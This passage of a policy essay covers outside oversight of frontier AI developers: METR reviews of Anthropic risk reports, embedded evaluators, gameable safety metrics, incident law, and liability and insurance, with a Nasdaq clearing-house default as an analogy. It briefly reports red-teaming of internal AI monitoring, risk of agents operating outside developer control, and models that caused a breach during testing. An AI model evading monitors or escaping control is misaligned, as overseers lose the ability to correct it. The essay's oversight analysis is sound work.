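Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to review several of the reports. In May 2026, METR judged the evidence in one report inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

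In its next report, in August, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low instead of very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim.

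Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic in July was like a clearing house whose thin margin is enough because the market is calm. More capable models would reduce that safety even if the company's precautions stayed the same.

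METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would therefore have overestimated this part of Anthropic's buffer, and can't examine those examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight because they relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

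### Assessors inside the companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that a company gave them. In February and March of that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that looked at how they used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that such agents would start operating outside their developers' control.

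Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further in October by announcing employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

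Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, held around fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe which kinds were missing.

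In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to 2.

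Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees. But it does not depend on Anthropic for money, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is the harder problem, since a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report.

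OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail. The table compares these two agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

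| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Employee-like, for six staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within set limits | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |
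| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because the models in the Hugging Face breach did their damage during a test, before any question of release arose. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own structure. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

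In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wants to report that a manager cut a test short. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible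 and their work valuable but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

### Figures that need not reveal secrets

Developers could report several simple figures about their safety buffers without revealing how they train a model or how an attacker could get past its filters, though each figure could be manipulated.

| Figure | How a developer could game it | What would make that harder |
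|---|---|---|
| Days between the final model and its release | Call the model final early and keep changing it, or let days pass with little testing | Count from the last change to the model, and report staff hours as well |
| Exceptions granted to safety rules | Loosen a rule so that nobody needs an exception | Report rule changes alongside exceptions |
| Share of activity monitored | Leave risky activity out of the total, or count a cursory scan | Report customers, staff use and training separately |
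| Share of attacks that get past safeguards | Hire weak attackers or give them little time | Let outsiders choose the attackers and fix their budget |
| Distance from a danger threshold | Test half-heartedly, describe the result vaguely or move the threshold | Have outsiders repeat the test, and report the old threshold beside the new one |

Monitoring coverage is especially easy to overstate. A company could report 99% coverage by checking all of its 990 million customer conversations and none of the 10 million tasks done by its internal agents, even though the unmonitored 1% may include its most capable models. Anthropic's August report included a real example. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Testing the filters on the public product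 would not have revealed this gap.

Failure rates depend just as heavily on who attacks. If beginners get past a safeguard in 1 of 200 attempts and experts in 20 of 200, the company can truthfully report a failure rate of 0.5% or 10%. Small expert teams have found weaknesses that developers missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, two people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result, according to METR's list of its work.

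Comparing one company's figures over time is more reliable than comparing companies with each other. A developer that defines its "final" model loosely will report too many days of testing, but a fall from 20 days to 5 under the same definition would still be informative. The number of exceptions is the hardest figure to interpret, even over time, because zero could mean that the company follows its rules or that its staff have learned not to ask for exceptions.

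### Incidents, whistleblowers and subpoenas

Incident reports can reveal a thin safety buffer that routine figures don't show, if developers must file them. In September 2026, OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that this was "the big issue" and that other companies had no such policy either. OpenAI said it was working on one.

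California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. A broader definition would cover more near misses but would also give developers a stronger reason not to look for them. A rule could weaken this incentive by treating incidents more leniently when the developer finds and reports them itself.

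Whistleblowers can supply details missing from published figures, such as the original release date or a tester's objection that managers overruled. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who works on something else and sees that a test was skipped may have less protection.

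The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over documents, which voluntary assessors cannot do. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

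The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. To assess deception, it would compare what a company told its customers with what it did. This is a good check on a developer that advertises three weeks of testing and performs three days, but a developer that never said how long it tests would not have deceived anyone. Such an inquiry can therefore make published claims more reliable, but it can also lead companies to publish fewer of them.

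### Who should see the numbers

Publication lets customers, researchers and journalists react to a cut in safety, even if regulators lack the staff or will to act. But it can also show developers how much they could cut without becoming the least careful. Suppose three developers test their models for 30, 20 and 10 days, and each believes the others test for about 25. Once the figures are public, the most careful developer learns that it could halve its testing and still do more than one of its rivals. The least careful may feel pressure to test for longer, but only if someone whose opinion matters to it cares that it tests the least.

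In the race models described earlier, publishing safety buffers helps when rivals or customers will punish a company for cutting them. Otherwise, it mainly helps companies find the lowest standard they can get away with.

Developers have other reasons for secrecy, some of them good. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025) accepts that disclosure could leak competitive information or discourage companies from discovering risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. It suggests sharing different amounts of information with governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries.

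A supervisor could receive the unredacted evidence without passing it to a competitor. The EU's AI Office can already demand it from developers, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a summary is much weaker evidence than a clearing house's quarterly figures, because the developer chooses what to measure. A supervisor would need the same figures from every company, and access to enough logs and test results to check them.

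Most of the exact figures on safety buffers should probably go only to a supervisor, but the public should at least learn of serious incidents, rule changes and whether a developer has cut its testing or monitoring. The supervisor could also publish the industry's range a year late, so that the figures would be less useful to a company deciding how long to test its next model. But because there are only a handful of leading developers, rivals could often guess which figure belonged to which company.

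## Would developers keep wider margins if they bore the losses?

Outsiders can rarely measure an AI developer's safety buffer, but they could make the developer pay for the losses when that buffer fails. Clearing houses work partly this way. If a member defaults and its own collateral runs out, the other members cover most of the remaining loss, so they have a reason to resist margins that are too thin. Pirrong argues that the people who bear the consequences of a clearing house's risk decisions should control those decisions. He adds that sharing losses creates moral hazard, because a member that takes too much risk passes part of its losses to others.

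Members also have less reason to challenge low margins individually than as a group. Suppose one of 50 equal members gets a margin discount that raises the others' combined expected losses by €5 million a year. Each of the other 49 can expect to lose only about €100,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of the staff needed to examine the margin model.

### One trader's default in Stockholm

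In September 2018, the members of Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, paid for losses because a margin that had looked ample was too small. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had used electricity futures to bet that German and Nordic power prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German policy on carbon emissions pushed them apart, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

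On 10 September, the gap between the two prices widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) reports that the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60 and that the margin model allowed for about €4. Aas could not fully meet a demand for more collateral that day, and the clearing house declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

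By these figures, a back-test on the gap would have found no breach in seven years. But BIS identifies two weaknesses. The clearing house halved the margin because it assumed that German and Nordic prices would continue to move together. If each side of the bet needs a margin of 100, the trader posts 100 instead of 200. If the prices then move apart and each side loses 60, the total loss of 120 exceeds the trader's margin, even though each side lost less than 100. The clearing house also charged nothing extra for the position's size, although the position was expensive to sell because it made up a large part of a shrinking market.

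Nasdaq invited four of its 166 commodity members to bid for the position. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, or 6%, and the other members' default fund covered the remaining €107 million. The members had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default*. Each had to pay in about 68% of its previous contribution.

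Nasdaq's share of the cost grew later. It paid the members about €20 million, and its rules gave them first claim on any money recovered from Aas. Nasdaq estimated their final losses at 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor (SEK), or roughly €24 million to €33 million at the 2018 exchange rate. Including its lost capital, the payment to members and a fine of about €24 million, Nasdaq paid around €51 million, more than all the other members together. It also risked losing business. *BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures* reports that one member told Risk.net it was giving notice to leave.

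After the default, Nasdaq raised its margins, with the stated aim of moving risk from the default fund to the owner of each portfolio. It also increased the amount of its own capital that it would lose before any of the members' money, from SEK 70 million to SEK 200 million. The increase was initially for 90 days, but that December Nasdaq Clearing (2018) announced that it would stay "until further notice".

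It is unknown whether competition had kept Aas's margin low. BIS says it is unclear why the surcharge was missing. It mentions that some observers think competitive pressure can affect margins, but it has no evidence that this happened with Aas.

### What the Swedish regulator punished

Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million in January 2021, mostly for failings other than the margin on Aas's position. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) objects that Nasdaq required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, however large its positions. Nasdaq checked members' finances only once a year, using their latest annual reports. Aas was the only private individual among the commodity members, and the published rules indicated only indirectly that Nasdaq accepted individuals. The members were therefore insuring a risk they had little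 chance of knowing about, and some of them were municipalities and municipal companies without the margin experts a bank would have.

Nasdaq had also announced in September 2018 that it had "closed out" the portfolio. In fact it had bought contracts that roughly offset Aas's positions, and it kept both sets until June 2019. The regulator found that this exposed the clearing house and its members to further losses.

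The fine also covered a separate error in the margin calculation. In 2015 Nasdaq had failed to convert some contracts from kronor to euros before offsetting them against others. On 26 November 2018, the margins it collected were about €50 million too low, and one member accounted for €42 million of that. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established a link between this error and the losses from Aas's default.

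The regulator examined the margin model behind those losses in a separate case. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found deficiencies in how Nasdaq calculated margins and in the size of the default fund, but the regulator closed the case without a penalty because Nasdaq had a plan to correct them. In the case that led to the fine, an appeal court upheld the findings of breaches but thought the fine disproportionate and cut it to SEK 250 million (Kammarrätten i Stockholm, 2022). The cut became final in October 2023, five years after the default, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

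### Does more money at risk lead to better margins?

One default cannot show whether a larger stake makes clearing houses more careful. In *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, Huang and Takáts looked for a link between the two in the quarterly disclosures of 39 clearing-house groups, with 120 services or legal entities, from late 2015 to the end of 2018. On average, each service had about $39 million of the clearing house's own money at risk ("skin in the game"), compared with a default fund of $1.3 billion and initial margin of $9 billion.

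When a service had more of its own capital at risk from a member's default, its margins did better on all five measures in the study, including the number of breaches and the size of the largest one. Capital that a default would not threaten showed no consistent relationship with these measures. The paper does not state the unit behind its main coefficients. If it is $1 million, an extra $10 million at risk goes with 2.4 fewer breaches, against an average of 12.6, and a largest breach about $15 million smaller, against an average of $62 million.

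These would be large effects, but the evidence for them is modest. Three of the five results, including the one for the largest breach, are significant only at the 10% level, and the model explains less than 1% of the variation in the number of breaches. Huang and Takáts also warn that the cause could run the other way, because a clearing house that trusts its margins may be more willing to put its own money at risk. A single event could also prompt both changes, as when Nasdaq raised its margins and its stake in the same month in response to the same default.

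The usual objection is that these stakes are too small to matter. Shareholders keep the fees from extra business, while members carry most of the risk. If a lower margin would bring a clearing house €1 million a year in fees and a default would cost it €7 million, the lower margin is profitable unless it raises the annual chance of that default by more than 14 percentage points. If the default would cost €51 million, as Aas's eventually did, that threshold falls to about 2 points. Compensation and fines can therefore restrain a clearing house much more than its formal stake does, but only if its managers expect them.

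In *Skin in the game*, Cont and Ghamami likewise show that when the clearing house's stake is too small, the surviving members are more exposed to losses than the clearing house. EU law sets a minimum stake, and Nasdaq's total stake across all its services was only 12% above it. The model in *I’ve got you under my skin* predicts that clearing houses want the smallest possible stake, while members prefer a larger one. It also predicts that clearing houses have a reason to keep initial margin above the required minimum, so a small stake doesn't necessarily mean a thin margin.

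### Liability for AI developers

AI developers have no members who agree in advance to share their losses. Most victims of a serious accident would be strangers to the company and would have to sue to recover their losses.

In the US, people seeking compensation from a developer would mainly rely on state law. To win a negligence claim, they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive. If all developers shortened their testing, each could therefore find it easier to defend its own short tests. Claiming that the product was defective avoids some of this problem, but US courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

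Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously. SB 53 does less for victims, because they cannot sue under it and must rely on the state's attorney general to enforce it. The Senate draft of September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies, but its effect would depend on who could sue and how much care courts required.

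The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury or damage to private property, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

Claims would often be hard to prove under any of these laws. If a terrorist had used three companies' models as well as ordinary textbooks, a court would struggle to determine which model made the attack possible. A developer that expects to pay for 30% of the harm it causes has only a 30% stake in preventing it. Even full liability might not be enough, since Choi and colleagues found that two firms facing the right level of liability can still release too early to get ahead of each other.

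### Insurance and a shared pool

Insurance could turn a rare, enormous loss into a yearly bill. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of harm. Before its own costs and profit, it would have to charge $20 million a year for a 2% annual chance of paying in full, and $10 million for a 1% chance. A developer that cut its risk from 2% to 1% would save $10 million a year if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. Otherwise, the developer would pay the same premium either way, and insurance would weaken its reason to be careful.

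Insurers have few past AI accidents to estimate such chances from, and they fear that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Some have chosen to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. These clauses affect companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

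Developers could instead insure one another, as US nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957. Each site generally carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to about $15.5 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

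A careless operator would lose less under this pool than under a clearing house's waterfall. After a $10 billion accident, insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe $100 million, wherever the accident happened. But this gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. Partly for that reason, and partly from fear of stricter regulation and lost public trust, the industry set up an institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that inspects its members' plants.

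A pool for AI could put more of the loss on the developer at fault. In a pool of five, for example, the developer at fault might pay the first $20 billion, and the other four might then pay up to $10 billion each. A $40 billion accident would cost the developer at fault $20 billion and each of the others $5 billion, an eighth of the loss. Developers would then have far more reason to check one another than any single reactor owner has.

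Developers would also be inspecting their competitors' most valuable secrets, and an agreement on whose models were safe enough to join the pool could raise the same antitrust problems as a joint pause. Each company's contribution would have to rise with the danger of its models. Otherwise developers would repeat Nasdaq's mistake of requiring the same capital from each member, however large its positions were.

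### When the loss is larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it is worth. Take a developer worth $500 billion that has a 50% chance of being held liable for any harm it causes.

| Harm | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | 50% |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion | 5% |
| $50 trillion | $250 billion | 0.5% |

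The developer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the first $500 billion. The same limit applies to the US nuclear pool, at a much lower amount. Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion, several times what the pool could pay.

One response is to fine developers for near misses, while they can still pay. If one in every 1,000 serious near misses leads to a $5 trillion catastrophe, a $5 billion fine for each near miss would charge developers the full expected harm in advance. But nobody knows the ratio, and if it were one in 100, the fine would have to be $50 billion.

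Nasdaq's currency error shows that a regulator can punish a thin margin without proof that it caused a loss. The Swedish regulator could do so because it had approved a margin model and could compare the amount collected with the amount the model required. AI regulators have no required amount to compare against. Nasdaq had also found and reported the error itself. To keep AI developers searching for near misses, regulators would have to fine them much less for those they report than for those they conceal.

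Compulsory insurance would work best for small developers. A company worth $100 million that causes $10 billion of harm can pay for only 1% of it. If it had to buy $10 billion of cover beforehand, an insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards and could refuse to insure it. Compulsory insurance would work less well for the largest developers, because no insurer could credibly promise to pay $5 trillion.

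Executives have even less money than their companies, so making them personally liable for damages would not cover losses that the companies cannot pay. Other penalties do not depend on the size of the harm. A law could ban executives from the industry, take back their shares or imprison them for knowingly hiding a failed test. This would put pressure on the people who decide whether to delay a release. It might also lead them to avoid written warnings, so it would be safer to punish concealment and false statements than honest misjudgements about risk.

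### A lawsuit to stop development

Four nonprofits sued in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to halt new AI models, not to win compensation. One of them, the consumer group Public Citizen, announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs base their complaint on the companies' own warnings and on recent cyberattacks by AI systems.

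The nonprofits' lawsuit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call several practices unlawful, including developing AGI and AI that improves itself. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

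A court order would apply before the harm and regardless of the company's worth, so it avoids the problem of a loss too large to pay. But a general halt would stop a careful developer and a careless one alike, so the threat of it gives neither a reason to widen its safety margin. An order that let a company resume once it had shown that its safeguards worked would give it that reason, though the judge would have to decide how much safety was enough. All the defendants except Meta also face the opposite complaint in the subscribers' September lawsuit, which alleges an agreement to slow down.
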